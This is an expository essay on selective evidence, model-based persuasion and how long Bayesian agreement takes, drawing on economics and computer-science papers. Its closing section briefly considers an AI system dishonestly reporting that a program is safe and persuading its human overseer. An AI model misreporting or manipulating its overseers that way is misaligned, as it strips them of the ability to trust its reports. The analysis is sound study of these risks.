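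Huiberts writes that she has not looked at the proof but believes the result because Lean, a program that checks proofs, has certified it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes such a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In terms of the repair, Huiberts learned the result of a calculation she had not run.

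How much she learned depends on what Lean checked. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena, advises readers to ask first whether the statement in the code matches the one in the paper. OpenAI had released a large batch of papers in October 2026, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. For about 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. In one paper, OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the code covers only one of the paper's corollaries. A reader who knew only that a paper in this batch came with Lean code should therefore have been about 87% sure that the code stated the main theorem. The Hirsch disproof came later, and its certificates cover the refutation and the main bounds, according to *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*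 (Faisal, 2026).

A reader also has to run the code, or trust someone who has. The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic produced in September 2026 is 13 million lines long. The Xena post reports that its author ran out of memory trying to check the proof, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Whether a listener can check an argument therefore depends on the listener's resources as well as on the argument. Anyone without such a machine has to take somebody's word for the result, so the speaker's honesty matters again.

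### Three points out of ten

A speaker usually offers a few considerations in favour of a claim rather than a proof. The listener may be able to check each one but not how the speaker chose them.

Suppose Ella and Finn both have a firm's accounts and want to know whether it will repay a loan. Both initially put the probability of repayment at 50%. Finn, who wants Ella to lend the money, works out ten financial ratios from the accounts. Each ratio has a 2/3 chance of looking good if the firm will repay and 1/3 if it won't, independently of the others. A good ratio therefore doubles the odds of repayment and a bad one halves them. Finn finds three good ratios and seven bad ones, and tells Ella only about the three good ones.

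Ella checks them against the accounts and finds that Finn calculated all three correctly. Her conclusion should depend on how she thinks he chose them.

| What Ella believes about Finn | Her probability of repayment |
|---|---|
| He worked out only these three ratios | 89% |
| He worked out ten, and would stop at three good ones even if he found more | 59% |
| He is equally likely to have worked out three or ten, and mentions every good one | 51% |
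| He worked out ten, and mentions every good one | 6% |

The first row is the naive reading. Three good ratios multiply the odds by eight, from 1:1 to 8:1.

In the second row, Ella has learned only that at least three of the ten ratios were good. The chance of that is 99.7% if the firm will repay and 70% if it won't, so Finn's report is weak evidence.

In the last row, Ella can infer that the other seven ratios were bad. Together they divide the odds by 128, to 1:16. She would have reached the same odds by working out all ten ratios herself, and Finn's attempt to persuade her has backfired.

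According to a post on Econlib, an argument for a claim should lower the listener's confidence in the claim if the argument is less convincing than expected. If Ella knows that Finn has worked out ten ratios and mentions every good one, hearing five would leave her confidence in repayment at 50%. Hearing four would lower it to 20%, even though all four are correct and favour repayment.

If Ella is always naive, her opinions will drift predictably. Suppose she and Finn discuss many firms, half of which will repay, and he always works out ten ratios and reports every good one. Her probability of repayment will average about 93% after she hears him, whereas it would average 50% if she allowed for his selection. The receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment were closer to the naive Ella, since they were not suspicious enough of silence until they had repeated feedback.

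Unlike the buyer in Grossman's example, who cannot open the box and count the apples, Ella has the accounts and could calculate the other seven ratios. Finn can mislead her only because calculating them takes time, or because she doesn't think to do it.

### Is it harder to find a persuasive message than to accept one?

Finn's selection was easy because he could judge each ratio separately and report the good ones, but facts often interact. Suppose a die shows a 1, and a speaker wants the listener to believe that the roll is a 1 or a 2, which has a prior probability of 1/3. "It's 1, 3 or 4" leaves the probability at 1/3, and so does "it's 1, 5 or 6", but together they make the claim certain. A speaker who tested the facts one at a time would have discarded both. Ten facts can make 1,024 different selections, including the empty one, and forty can make more than a trillion.

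Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, turned this search into a formal problem. Given a list of true facts, a claim and a target probability, the speaker must determine whether some selection of the facts would raise the listener's probability for the claim to the target. Wojtowicz proved that this problem is *NP-complete*. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed selection reaches the target, but no method can quickly find such a selection whenever one exists, unless a huge class of other problems that computer scientists believe to be hard can also be solved quickly. The conjecture that they are hard, known as P ≠ NP, remains unproven.

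*Complexity Results of Persuasion* (Grastien, 2025) identifies a mistake in Wojtowicz's proof. The proof considers only speakers who want to make the listener certain, and their problem is easy. Each true fact can only rule out states, so if some selection of facts rules out every state in which the claim is false, the full list does too. The speaker can therefore report everything and see whether it works. With a target below certainty, an extra fact may also rule out states in which the claim is true, so the speaker has to choose which facts to report. Grastien gives a new proof that this general version is hard, so the theorem still holds.

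The result concerns the worst case, and Wojtowicz accepts that cherry-picking is sometimes easy, as it was for Finn. He also writes that the time the search takes can grow exponentially with the number of facts, but P ≠ NP alone doesn't imply this. Such claims usually rest on a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI said in October 2026 that one of its AI systems had disproved it. A disproof would not establish that P equals NP, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, so finding a persuasive selection could still be hard even if the search time grew more slowly than Wojtowicz thought.

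A more important assumption is that the listener, like Ella in the first row of the table, updates on the reported facts and ignores how the speaker chose them. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (2020) studies listeners who do consider that choice. A computer can then always quickly find an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing its own. But if the speaker can commit in advance to a rule for presenting evidence, even approximating the best rule can be computationally hard, unless P = NP.

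Wojtowicz thinks people can be persuaded even when all the relevant information is public partly because checking an argument is easier than finding one. They could have put the argument together themselves, but it takes much less effort to let somebody else do it. He compares persuasive messages to mathematical proofs, which are also easier to check than to find. The comparison holds for the amount of work involved, but the two checks establish different things. When Ella multiplies 89 by 97, she confirms that 8,633 isn't prime, and nothing Finn has left out could change that. When she confirms that three good ratios would justify a probability of 89%, the firm's chance of repaying may still be 6% given what Finn has left out.

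## Can a new interpretation of shared data persuade?

When Ella checked Finn's three good ratios, she already knew how much a good ratio should raise her estimate of the chance that the firm would repay. People often have the facts without knowing what they indicate, and a speaker can offer them an interpretation. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) analysed this kind of persuasion in *Using Models to Persuade*.

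In their framework, the speaker and the listener have the same data and the same prior about the question. The speaker proposes a *model*, which specifies how likely the data would have been in each possible state. The listener compares it with a *default model*, the interpretation they would otherwise use, and adopts whichever makes the data more probable. The listener then updates by Bayes' rule as if the adopted model were certainly right.

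Suppose an entrepreneur's first two start-ups failed and the next three succeeded. An investor starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. By default, she assumes the rate has never changed, so she gives the sixth start-up a 4/7 (57%) chance of success. The entrepreneur tells her that everything changed after the second failure, so only the last three results matter. On that model, the chance is 4/5 (80%).

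The default model gives this exact sequence of results a probability of 1/60. The entrepreneur's model gives it 1/3 (for two failures) times 1/4 (for three successes), or 1/12, which is five times as high. The investor therefore adopts the entrepreneur's model, even if the success rate never changed.

### Fit and movement

Schwartzstein and Sunderam call the probability that a model gives to the data its *fit*. For any state s, Bayes' rule gives

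posterior of s = prior of s × (probability of the data in s) ÷ fit.

The probability of the data in s is at most 1, so the posterior is at most the prior divided by the fit. The listener adopts only models that fit at least as well as the default, so no speaker can raise the posterior above the prior divided by the default's fit.

In the paper's main example, a broker wants Pat to invest in a fund that had high returns last year. Pat thinks 20% of funds are good and will invest only if he thinks this one has at least a 50% chance of being good.

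| Model | Chance of high returns for a good fund | Chance of high returns for a bad fund | Fit | Pat's probability of "good" if he adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pat's default | 75% | 25% | 35% | 43% |
| "Only good funds have high returns" | 100% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| The broker's best acceptable model | 100% | 18.75% | 35% | 57% |
| "Every fund had high returns" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% |

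The second model would make Pat certain, but it also implies that high returns are rarer than he thinks, so he rejects it. The broker does better by admitting that some bad funds also have high returns. That model fits as well as Pat's own, so he invests.

If Pat's default had a fit of 40%, the limit would be 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 50%. If it fit any better, no model could persuade him to invest.

A listener who finds the data hard to explain is easier to persuade. The investor's default model gave the entrepreneur's record a probability of only 1/60, so if she were willing to consider any model, a well-chosen one could raise her belief to 99%. More data can make a listener easier to persuade, because a long run of chance results is improbable under almost any default model. Extra data protects the listener only if its meaning is not in dispute.

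### When speakers compete

Suppose a rival adviser wants Pat to keep his money. The rival proposes the last model in the table, in which the whole market rose and every fund had high returns. Its fit is 100%, so Pat prefers it to the broker's model and stays at 20%. With the data alone, he would have reached 43%.

A model that makes the data certain in every state leaves the listener's beliefs at the prior. Its fit is 1, so no state's posterior can exceed its prior, and none can fall below it because the probabilities must add up to 1. Any model that changes the listener's beliefs has a fit below 1, so a speaker who opposes the change can undo it by saying that the data were bound to turn out as they did. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that when two speakers want to move a listener in opposite directions, and the listener will consider any model, the listener ends up back at the prior.

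In a trial, this would mean that after hearing the lawyers' closing speeches, jurors learn nothing from evidence that is open to interpretation, unless they refuse to consider some models. They would still learn from evidence with an undisputed meaning.

Telling the truth can be a disadvantage in such a contest. If someone correctly tells the investor that the entrepreneur's success rate never changed, a rival can still raise her estimate to 99%. If she instead hears a false model that leads her to the same beliefs as the true one but fits the record 29 times better, the rival can raise her estimate to at most 76%.

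### Why an exact Bayesian would not move

An exact Bayesian has a prior over models as well as over states. Suppose the investor always thought there was a 10% chance that the entrepreneur's success rate would change once, and that the change was equally likely to come after any of the first four start-ups. Her prior probability for a change after the second start-up was therefore 2.5%. The five results raise that probability to 11% and lower the probability of no change from 90% to 80%. Averaging over all the models, she gives the sixth start-up a 61% chance of success. The entrepreneur's pitch doesn't change her estimate, because she has already taken into account the possibility of a change after the second start-up.

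Schwartzstein and Sunderam note that their listener acts like someone with a peculiar prior over models, which assigns zero probability to every model the listener has not heard and equal probability to the rest. The listener then picks the most probable model instead of averaging across models.

The exact Bayesian also takes into account that the speaker chose the model after seeing the data. Suppose there has been only one start-up, and the investor initially expected a success rate of 50%. If the start-up succeeded, the entrepreneur can say that founders with a success rate above 50% always succeed the first time and the others always fail. If it failed, the entrepreneur can say that the better founders always fail the first time and the others always succeed. Either story fits the result as well as the default model does and raises the investor's expected success rate to 75%. An investor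 open to both stories will therefore end up at 75% whatever happened. An exact Bayesian would realise that she was going to hear a well-fitting story in either case, and would learn nothing from it.

### Could anyone hold such a prior?

Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people have no prior over models because they need experts to supply the models. They compare this to comedy, where an audience can tell whether a joke is funny but could not have written it.

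Rational agents may not have considered every interpretation of their shared data, because the number of possible models is so large. The crudest models of a firm's results over ten years assign one particular sequence of successes and failures to every good firm and a different one to every bad firm. There are 1,024 possible sequences, so there are more than a million of these models, even before allowing for chance. In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a prior that covers every computable way of generating data, but no computer can calculate it exactly.

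People could instead give each new model a weight when they hear it. But they would have to judge how plausible they would have found the model before seeing the data, even though they already know how well it fits.

Listeners can also require an interpretation to fit the data better when the speaker has an interest in the outcome. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that this still allows misleading persuasion and tends to make listeners less responsive to all data, including data they should learn from.

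Data that arrive after the speaker has committed to a model provide a better check. In the business book *Good to Great* (2001), Jim Collins studied 11 companies chosen because their shares had done exceptionally well for 15 years, and described what had made them great. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculated that a model in which the companies' average returns changed at the start of those 15 years made the record eight times as probable as a model with no change did. When they added nearly 20 more years of returns, during which the companies did slightly worse than the market, the same model made the longer record 25% less probable than the no-change model did. But a listener who has to decide now cannot wait for such data.

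### Advisers and investors with the same data

In a simple enough setting, an experimenter can give people the complete prior. Barron and Fries (2024) did this in an online experiment in *Narrative Persuasion*. Participants saw whether an imaginary company had succeeded or failed in each of ten years. They knew that its chief executive had changed once, after one of years 2 to 8, and that the company's chance of success was constant under each executive. They also knew that every possible year of change was equally likely, as was every pair of success rates.

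Investors earned more for accurately estimating the success rate under the current executive. Before answering, each received a message from an adviser stating when the change had happened and what the success rate was before and after it. A third of the advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was high, a third if it was low and a third if it was accurate. Investors knew these proportions but not which type of adviser they had.

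In the *Symmetric* treatment, advisers saw only the ten results, and investors knew this. One record that Barron and Fries discuss runs failure, success, success, failure, four successes, failure, success. An adviser who wants a high estimate can say that the success rate rose from 50% to 83% after year 4, which fits the record at least as well as any other message. An adviser who wants a low estimate can say that the rate fell from 75% to 50% after year 8, which fits about two-thirds as well. An exact Bayesian would ignore both advisers and reach an estimate of 66% by averaging over every possible year of change and success rate.

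Over ten rounds, the 180 investors in this treatment gave higher estimates when their adviser wanted a high one and lower estimates when their adviser wanted a low one. In *Narrative Persuasion 3*, the registration of a follow-up experiment, Barron and Fries (2025) put the baseline level of persuasion in this treatment at 4.8 percentage points.

The instructions gave these investors a prior over models, but they lacked the result of a long calculation. A third of the advisers had a reason to do that calculation well, so an investor who had not done it could sensibly give the message some weight. The shift in estimates alone therefore doesn't show that investors choose models by fit.

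A second treatment tested this more directly. The same participants played five more rounds in which each investor received one message from a human adviser and one from a computer, without knowing which was which, and chose between them. In four rounds, the computer gave the true current success rate, but the rest of its message was either the best-fitting explanation or a random one. Investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's message when the computer's explanation fitted well. In the remaining round, the computer's message was entirely true, and investors still chose the human's 49% of the time.

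Barron and Fries also found that advisers seemed to anticipate the importance of fit. Those who wanted a high estimate overstated the current executive's success rate and understated the previous one's, which made the whole message fit the record better. Advisers who faced a better-fitting rival message sent better-fitting messages themselves and exaggerated less, as Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory predicts. They could not go as far as saying that the record was inevitable, because the experiment required every message to describe two constant success rates.

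Other experiments suggest that people give too much weight to fit. *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) cites a 2026 experiment by Chiara Aina and Schneider in which many participants relied only on the best-fitting model instead of averaging across models, as a Bayesian would.

### Attempts to protect investors

Barron and Fries tested three ways of protecting investors, each with 180 participants. They told investors what their adviser stood to gain, asked them to form their own view before reading the message, or hid the company's record from the adviser. None of these brought the average investor's estimate closer to the truth.

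In all three, however, the advisers knew the true success rates, unlike in the Symmetric treatment. When advisers knew these rates, those who wanted a high or low estimate left investors 5.1 points further from the truth than those who wanted an accurate one. But about 30% of the messages from these biased advisers were true, so an investor who distrusted all of them would also lose good information.

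This may be why disclosing the advisers' incentives did not help on average. Without disclosure, a biased adviser's lie left investors 9.3 points further from the truth than an honest message did. Disclosure cut this to 5.4 points. But it also seemed to make investors do slightly worse when a biased adviser was honest, though that difference could be due to chance.

When advisers have no private information, an exact Bayesian loses nothing by ignoring them, so disclosure might work better. In 2025, Barron and Fries registered a follow-up designed to test disclosure in the Symmetric setting, along with a warning that advisers may bias their messages and know nothing extra.

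Even people with a settled model of the data may be open to persuasion if they apply it badly. Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Yourself*, told participants exactly how likely each signal was in each of two states. Some signals were equally likely in both and so should have had no effect, but participants often revised their estimates after seeing one, as if the two states were now equally likely. They did this most often when these signals were clues in a story, less often when they were draws from an urn, and almost never when the same story replaced those clues with statements that there was no information. A speaker could therefore weaken a listener's well-founded belief by adding true but irrelevant details.

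### Causal stories

Many of the models people offer each other are claims about what causes what. In *Causal Narratives*, Kendall and Charles (2022) showed experimentally that giving people a causal story changes their beliefs. They also studied what happens when people pass such stories on without trying to persuade anyone.

Burkovskaya and Starkov worked out what a speaker can achieve with causal claims when the listener sees exact statistics for every variable the speaker mentions. Because the data contain no random noise, a causal model either matches the statistics or contradicts them.

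They first consider a naive listener, who accepts any causal claim that the statistics do not contradict. A correlation between two variables is compatible with causation in either direction. A business school can therefore persuade such a listener that an MBA raises earnings just by pointing out that people with MBAs earn more.

A sophisticated listener accepts the school's claim that MBAs raise earnings only if the statistics rule out every alternative, such as high earners choosing to take MBAs. Suppose the school also shows her figures on job experience. Experience and MBAs are unrelated in the whole population, but they are related among people with the same earnings. If high earnings led people to take MBAs, then experience, which goes with high earnings, would be related to MBAs in the whole population too. The figures fit only one causal model of these three variables, in which experience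 and MBAs both raise earnings, so she accepts the claim.

The claim may still be false. Suppose MBAs have no effect on earnings, but ability and social skills make people more likely both to take an MBA and to earn more. Among people with the same earnings, those with less experience tend to have more ability, and so are more likely to have an MBA. This produces the pattern that convinced her. She mistakenly considered only models of the three variables she had seen.

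An employer who wants to correct her has a harder task than the school did, because the employer has to reveal every common cause of MBAs and earnings, and there could be many. Telling her only about ability is not enough, since MBAs and earnings are still correlated among people of equal ability.

Sophistication does give her some protection. Burkovskaya and Starkov proved that no selection of variables can persuade a sophisticated listener that causation runs in the wrong direction. If higher earnings led people to take MBAs, the school could not convince her that MBAs lead to higher earnings.

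The figures on experience were new to the sophisticated listener, so the school persuaded her partly with evidence. The naive listener may already have known everything the school knew about MBAs and earnings. The school's claim still changed his mind, because the figures fitted several explanations and he had never decided how likely each was.

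## How much conversation does agreement take, and can imperfect reasoners manage it?

The proof that a Bayesian dialogue ends in agreement limits the dialogue's length only by the size of the table of possibilities. If two people each know the answers to 30 yes-or-no questions that the other can't answer, the table has about a billion rows and a billion columns. Honest, rational people might therefore keep disagreeing because they run out of time. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), started from this conjecture but proved something close to the opposite.

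Aaronson proved a limit on how many messages two people with a common prior need to reach approximate agreement. They take turns stating their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1, such as a probability. They need at most 1/(δε²) messages for their estimates to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, getting within 10 percentage points with 90% probability takes at most 1/(0.1 × 0.1²) = 1,000 messages. The limit does not depend on how much each person knows.

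### Why each disagreement uses up some error

The proof keeps track of *squared error*, the square of the difference between an estimate and the true value, averaged over the prior.

Suppose Alice states her estimate and Bob updates on it. Across all the states in which Alice would have given that figure, Bob's new estimates average out to the same figure. Alice's error is therefore Bob's error plus the gap between their estimates. These two parts are uncorrelated, because Bob has already used everything he knows, including the size of the gap. Their average squares therefore add up:

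Alice's squared error = Bob's squared error + average squared gap.

In the dialogue about the die, agent 1 knows whether the roll is odd or even, and agent 1's estimate of the probability of a six has an average squared error of 1/9. After hearing that estimate, agent 2 has an estimate with an average squared error of 1/12. The difference, 1/36, equals the average squared gap between the two estimates.

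If the estimates still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the average squared gap is more than δε², so the message has reduced the error by more than that. The error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times. (An exact Bayesian's error in fact starts at no more than 1/4, so 250 messages are enough in the example with 0.1 and 0.1.)

The two people don't have to state exact figures either. Aaronson imagines an onlooker, Charlie, who shares their prior and hears every message but has no information of his own. Alice and Bob can both work out Charlie's estimate, so each only has to say whether their own is well above it, well below it or about the same. This still takes on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, although the proof multiplies that by 3,072, a constant Aaronson did not try to reduce. People can therefore reach rough agreement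 using rounded messages, even though rounding can keep them from pooling what they know, as it did with the slightly loaded die.

### What the bound does not promise

The probability of success is an average over the shared prior. Some conversations may last much longer, and Aaronson conjectures that guaranteeing agreement in every state can take a number of bits proportional to the total amount the two people know. If the prior is badly wrong, the bound doesn't guarantee how often they will actually agree.

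The two also need to agree only at some point in the conversation. They might nearly agree for a long time and then disagree sharply at the next step.

The standard dialogue sometimes takes almost 1/ε² messages. In Aaronson's example, Alice and Bob each hold a sequence of +1s and −1s that the other can't see, and they estimate a quantity that depends on products of her entries with his. Alice's first estimate reveals her first entry. This lets Bob work out a product that Alice can't, so his reply differs from her estimate. His reply reveals an entry that lets her work out another product, and so each message settles one disagreement but creates a new one of about the same size.

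In the same example, Alice and Bob could agree by sending just one short message each. Each reports a few entries, adding more random noise to each successive one, so that the disagreement fades out instead of moving along the sequence. So the standard dialogue isn't always the quickest way to agree. The best lower bound Aaronson could prove on the communication needed by any method grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

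### Agents who cannot do the calculations

An exact Bayesian who is uncertain about 10,000 yes-or-no facts needs a prior over 2^10,000 states, which no one could store or update. Aaronson therefore also considered agents whose only abilities are to compute the quantity of interest in any given state and to draw random states from any cell of either person's initial partition. These agents estimate probabilities by averaging over samples.

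Sampling errors cause trouble when an exact estimate lies on the border between two messages. If Alice should say "medium" but a tiny error makes her say "high", Bob will draw the wrong conclusion. To fix this, Aaronson has both of them add random noise to their messages, so that a small error only slightly changes the chance of each message.

Agreement alone is too easy a test, because two people who ignored their evidence and both said "one half" would pass it. Aaronson therefore requires the agents to imitate exact Bayesians so well that a referee with unlimited computing power, who sees the transcript and everything both agents know, can hardly tell the difference. He proved that they can do this in a number of steps that doesn't depend on how much they know.

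But the number of steps grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). With ε and δ both at 0.1, that expression is a billion, so the number of steps would have hundreds of millions of digits. Aaronson accepted that the procedure was impractical but expected others to improve it considerably. He also assumed the two abilities, and drawing random states that fit what one knows can itself be a hard problem. So limited computing power doesn't rule out agreement in principle, but the proof gives little reason to think a real reasoner could reach it this way.

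### A track record instead of a prior

In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) replace exact updating with a method that takes much less computation and doesn't require a common prior. Their main example is a doctor and a diagnostic model who see a new patient each day. The model was trained on far more patients than the doctor has met, while the doctor notices things that are hard to record as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. They take turns stating a probability that the patient has a disease until their estimates are within ε of each other. Then they learn whether the patient has the disease and move on to the next one.

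*Conversation calibration* replaces the requirement of exact updating. In every round, a party's predictions must be right on average for each combination of its own prediction and the other party's previous one. For example, suppose the model opens with 80% and the doctor answers 60%. If the doctor is conversation-calibrated, 60% of the patients for whom this happens have the disease.

On those days, the model's average squared error is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8², or 0.28. The doctor's is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. The difference is 0.04, the square of the gap between 80% and 60%. Aaronson's proof uses the same arithmetic, but here the averages come from the patients' actual outcomes instead of a prior. Collina and colleagues therefore get the same bound for all but a fraction δ of days in a long enough series. The final predictions are also more accurate overall than either party's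 first ones, and longer conversations improve them more.

The doctor may prefer to discuss treatments instead of probabilities. Each party then names the treatment it thinks best, and they agree when each thinks the other's choice is at most ε worse than its own on a scale from 0 to 1. The matching condition, *conversation decision calibration*, requires a party's predictions to be right on average for each combination of the two treatments most recently named.

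| What the parties exchange | Most rounds needed | With ε = δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A prediction of one quantity | 1/(ε²δ) | 1,000 |
| Predictions of d quantities | d/(ε²δ) | 1,000 × d |
| Recommended actions | 1/(εδ) | 100 |

Actions take fewer rounds because each disagreement leads to a larger improvement. Roughly, a party who rejects the other's treatment expects to gain more than ε by switching, and calibration ensures that such gains occur on average. The benefit to patients therefore rises by about ε with each disagreement, whereas squared error falls by only ε². The number of possible outcomes does not affect the number of rounds, but having more of them increases the number of days needed.

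### Both parties have to meet the condition

Suppose the doctor is stubborn and answers 60% even though 80% of these patients have the disease. The doctor's reply raises the squared error from the model's 0.16 to 0.20. The model is right to stay at 80%, the doctor stays at 60%, and they never agree.

Collina and colleagues show how to turn any predictive model into one that approximately meets the condition, whoever it is talking to, but they have no such method for the doctor. The condition is far weaker than exact updating, because an exact Bayesian with a correct prior would be right on average given the whole conversation, not only the last two predictions. But the doctor still has to meet it in every round that a good share of the conversations reach. If both parties round their predictions to the nearest ten points, each round has 121 possible pairs of predictions, and the averages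 are unreliable until there have been many patients in the pairs that matter.

The guarantee therefore applies to a long series of cases with known outcomes. Calibration in this sense isn't defined for a single question, such as whether Amy's painting is genuine. Collina and colleagues can extend their bounds to a single conversation, with slightly larger constants, only by again assuming exact Bayesians with a correct common prior.

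### When the agreed answer is a good one

Two people can agree on a prediction that is more accurate than either's first one and still leave most of their combined information unused. Alice and Bob used none of theirs when they agreed about whether their two dice matched. Kong and Schoenebeck rule out such cases by requiring that the two people's information be independent given the answer, but this is a strong assumption.

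Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, instead compare the agreed predictions with a benchmark, the best model from some chosen class that can use both parties' data. The agreed predictions do at least as well as the benchmark, up to a small error, if two conditions hold:

- Each party's predictions are at least as accurate as any model in a class that uses only that party's data. This has to hold separately for each combination of its own prediction and the other party's previous one.
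- Whenever a model using both parties' data beats a constant guess, at least one party has a model using only its own data that also beats a constant guess, even if only slightly.

The two dice fail the second condition if the benchmark includes a model that checks whether they match. That model is always right, but neither die alone improves the prediction.

*Collaborative Prediction* shows that when two exact Bayesians share a correct prior, whatever it is, their agreed estimate is at least as accurate as the best linear formula using both people's data. A linear formula multiplies each item by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If one surveyor knows a house's floor area, another knows its age, and the price is a weighted sum of the two, their agreed estimate will be about as accurate as if they had pooled their data. The agreed estimate in the two-dice example also meets this benchmark,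 but only because the best linear formula for whether the dice match always gives 1/6.

The results are worse when measured against the best decision the two agents could have reached by any means. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) construct cases in which two agents choose an action for a shared reward of at most 1. The agents immediately agree on which action is best but receive at most 2^(−c/2), where c is the number of bits the best method would need. If it would need ten bits, they may receive only 1/32.

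Such an agreement might not last if the conversation continued, so Bedaywi and colleagues also consider *lasting agreement*, in which the chosen action would never change again. Lasting agreement guarantees a reward of at least 2^(−c/2), but reaching it can take a number of rounds proportional to the number of possible observations each agent could have made. With a million possible observations, that could mean about a million rounds, even though either agent could have reported its observation in 20 bits. The bounds of Aaronson and of Collina and colleagues still hold, because they count the rounds until the parties first agree.

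Bedaywi and colleagues propose an algorithm in which agents report categories of observations instead of exchanging opinions. The algorithm sorts each agent's possible observations into a limited number of categories, chosen so that the discarded details would hardly affect any short conversation. This method comes within any chosen margin of a target reward. The length of the messages doesn't depend on how many observations are possible, but it can grow exponentially with the number of bits the best method would need. For perfect decisions, no efficient algorithm can avoid such growth in general unless P = NP. The algorithm also has to know how likely every pair of observations is, so it still relies on a shared prior.

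### People and AI systems with different priors

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asked how long people and capable AI systems would take to agree if they did not start with a common prior. The latest version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), considers N agents and M tasks, each with up to D possible states. The agents must agree, within ε, on how well each task's objective, such as honesty or privacy, is met, and must do so for all M tasks with probability at least 1 − δ.

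Nayebi's upper bound on the number of messages is of the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The second part adapts Aaronson's bound for groups and covers the conversation after the agents have found a common prior. The first part covers the messages needed to find one. Agents with different priors exchange estimates until their remaining beliefs could have come from a single prior. In the worst case, this happens only when everyone knows the exact state and their priors no longer matter. An agent's partition of D states can split at most D − 1 times before every cell contains a single state, so N agents can have almost ND splits between them. Each split may take about N messages, because information has to pass around the group.

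Suppose a task depends on 30 yes-or-no facts, so D is 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. With two agents, one task, ε and δ both 0.1, and constant factors ignored, the first part of the bound is about 4.3 billion messages and the second is about 1.3 million. Sending 4.3 billion messages at one per second would take more than 130 years, and each additional fact would double that time. With a common prior, the first part disappears. In a June 2026 talk on the paper, Nayebi noted that D is usually exponentially large in practice.

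Nayebi also proved three lower bounds on the number of bits that agents must exchange in the worst case. The bounds use ν, a measure of how far the agents' beliefs are from fitting a common prior.

| Methods of communication covered | Bits needed, at least of the order of |
|---|---|
| All | MN² × log(1/ε) |
| Those that leave the agents' beliefs no further apart than their priors were | MN² × (ν + log(1/ε)) |
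| Those that first establish a common prior, using messages in which each bit shifts the relative likelihood of any two states by a limited factor | MN² × (Dν + log(1/ε)) |

Nayebi concludes from the first row that aligning AI with all human values is intractable, and that developers should pick a short list of objectives. In the worst case, where progress on one task doesn't help with the next, the communication required grows in proportion to the number of tasks and the square of the number of agents. But people's actual values may overlap enough that much less is needed.

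Only the third row includes D, and it excludes the most obvious way to communicate, which is for Alice and Bob to report their cells directly. With 2³⁰ states, each can identify their cell in at most 30 bits, so after 60 bits they have nothing left to tell each other about the state. The third row doesn't allow these reports because they rule some states out completely, which changes the relative likelihood of states by more than any finite factor. The huge numbers therefore come from exchanging opinions in small steps. They matter most when neither side can interpret the other's raw data, which *Collaborative Prediction* describes as a typical problem between people and predictive models.

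A more serious problem with the upper bound is that its proof assumes that as long as agents disagree, someone will soon hear something surprising and be able to split a cell. Amy and Bill, who have the same evidence about the painting and know each other's priors, are a counterexample. When Amy says 80% and Bill says 20%, neither is surprised and no cell splits, so they never agree, even though the bound implies they would after a limited number of messages. The bound therefore requires the further assumption that whenever agents disagree, at least one of them still has something to learn.

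Nayebi also extends Aaronson's analysis of agents with limited computing power. Even for two agents who share a prior and need to agree only within 1/2, with probability 1/2, the bound on the number of steps is a number with about 19 trillion digits. Without a common prior, the bound also grows exponentially with D. Nayebi shows that this growth is sometimes unavoidable for methods based on sampling. If two priors differ only in a state with a one-in-a-million chance, the agents need about a million samples to notice the difference. A difference that small barely affects their overall estimates, so it matters mainly when the rare state is the one they worry about, such as a dangerous failure.

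### Why one bound depends on the number of states and the other does not

Collina and colleagues also don't assume a common prior, yet their bound doesn't depend on the number of states. The two results are compatible because the doctor and the diagnostic model learn each patient's outcome, while the agents in Nayebi's analysis hear only from each other.

Suppose Amy and Bill were dealers who assessed thousands of similar paintings, and a laboratory later identified the genuine ones. If Amy kept saying 80% and Bill kept answering 20%, the results would show that at least one of them was wrong on average. That dealer would not be conversation-calibrated, so the bound would not apply until they corrected their estimates. Conversation calibration therefore excludes from the start the kind of disagreement that Nayebi's agents have to resolve by talking.

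Much of the work then happens outside the conversation. The limit of 1,000 rounds applies to each patient and excludes the days the doctor and the model need to build up a calibrated record. If the laboratory never reported back, Amy and Bill could go for years without learning which of them was wrong, and they could not use the bound to predict how long they would disagree.

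## Which assumptions fail when people oversee AI?

People who oversee AI systems often have to judge advice before anyone knows whether it is right. Suppose Maya has to decide whether to release a program that an AI system has written, and the system reports that the program is safe. Five assumptions would limit how far the two could disagree and how far the system could persuade her: Maya and the system have the same evidence, they share a prior, they both update exactly, their rationality is common knowledge, and the system reports its opinion honestly.

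All five can fail, with different consequences. The table gives the result when one fails and the other four hold.

| Assumption that fails | Can they knowingly keep disagreeing? | Can the system persuade Maya? |
|---|---|---|
| Same evidence | No | Yes |
| Common prior | Yes | No |
| Exact updating | Yes | Yes, if it is Maya who updates inexactly |
| Common knowledge of rationality | No | No |
| Honest reporting | No | No |

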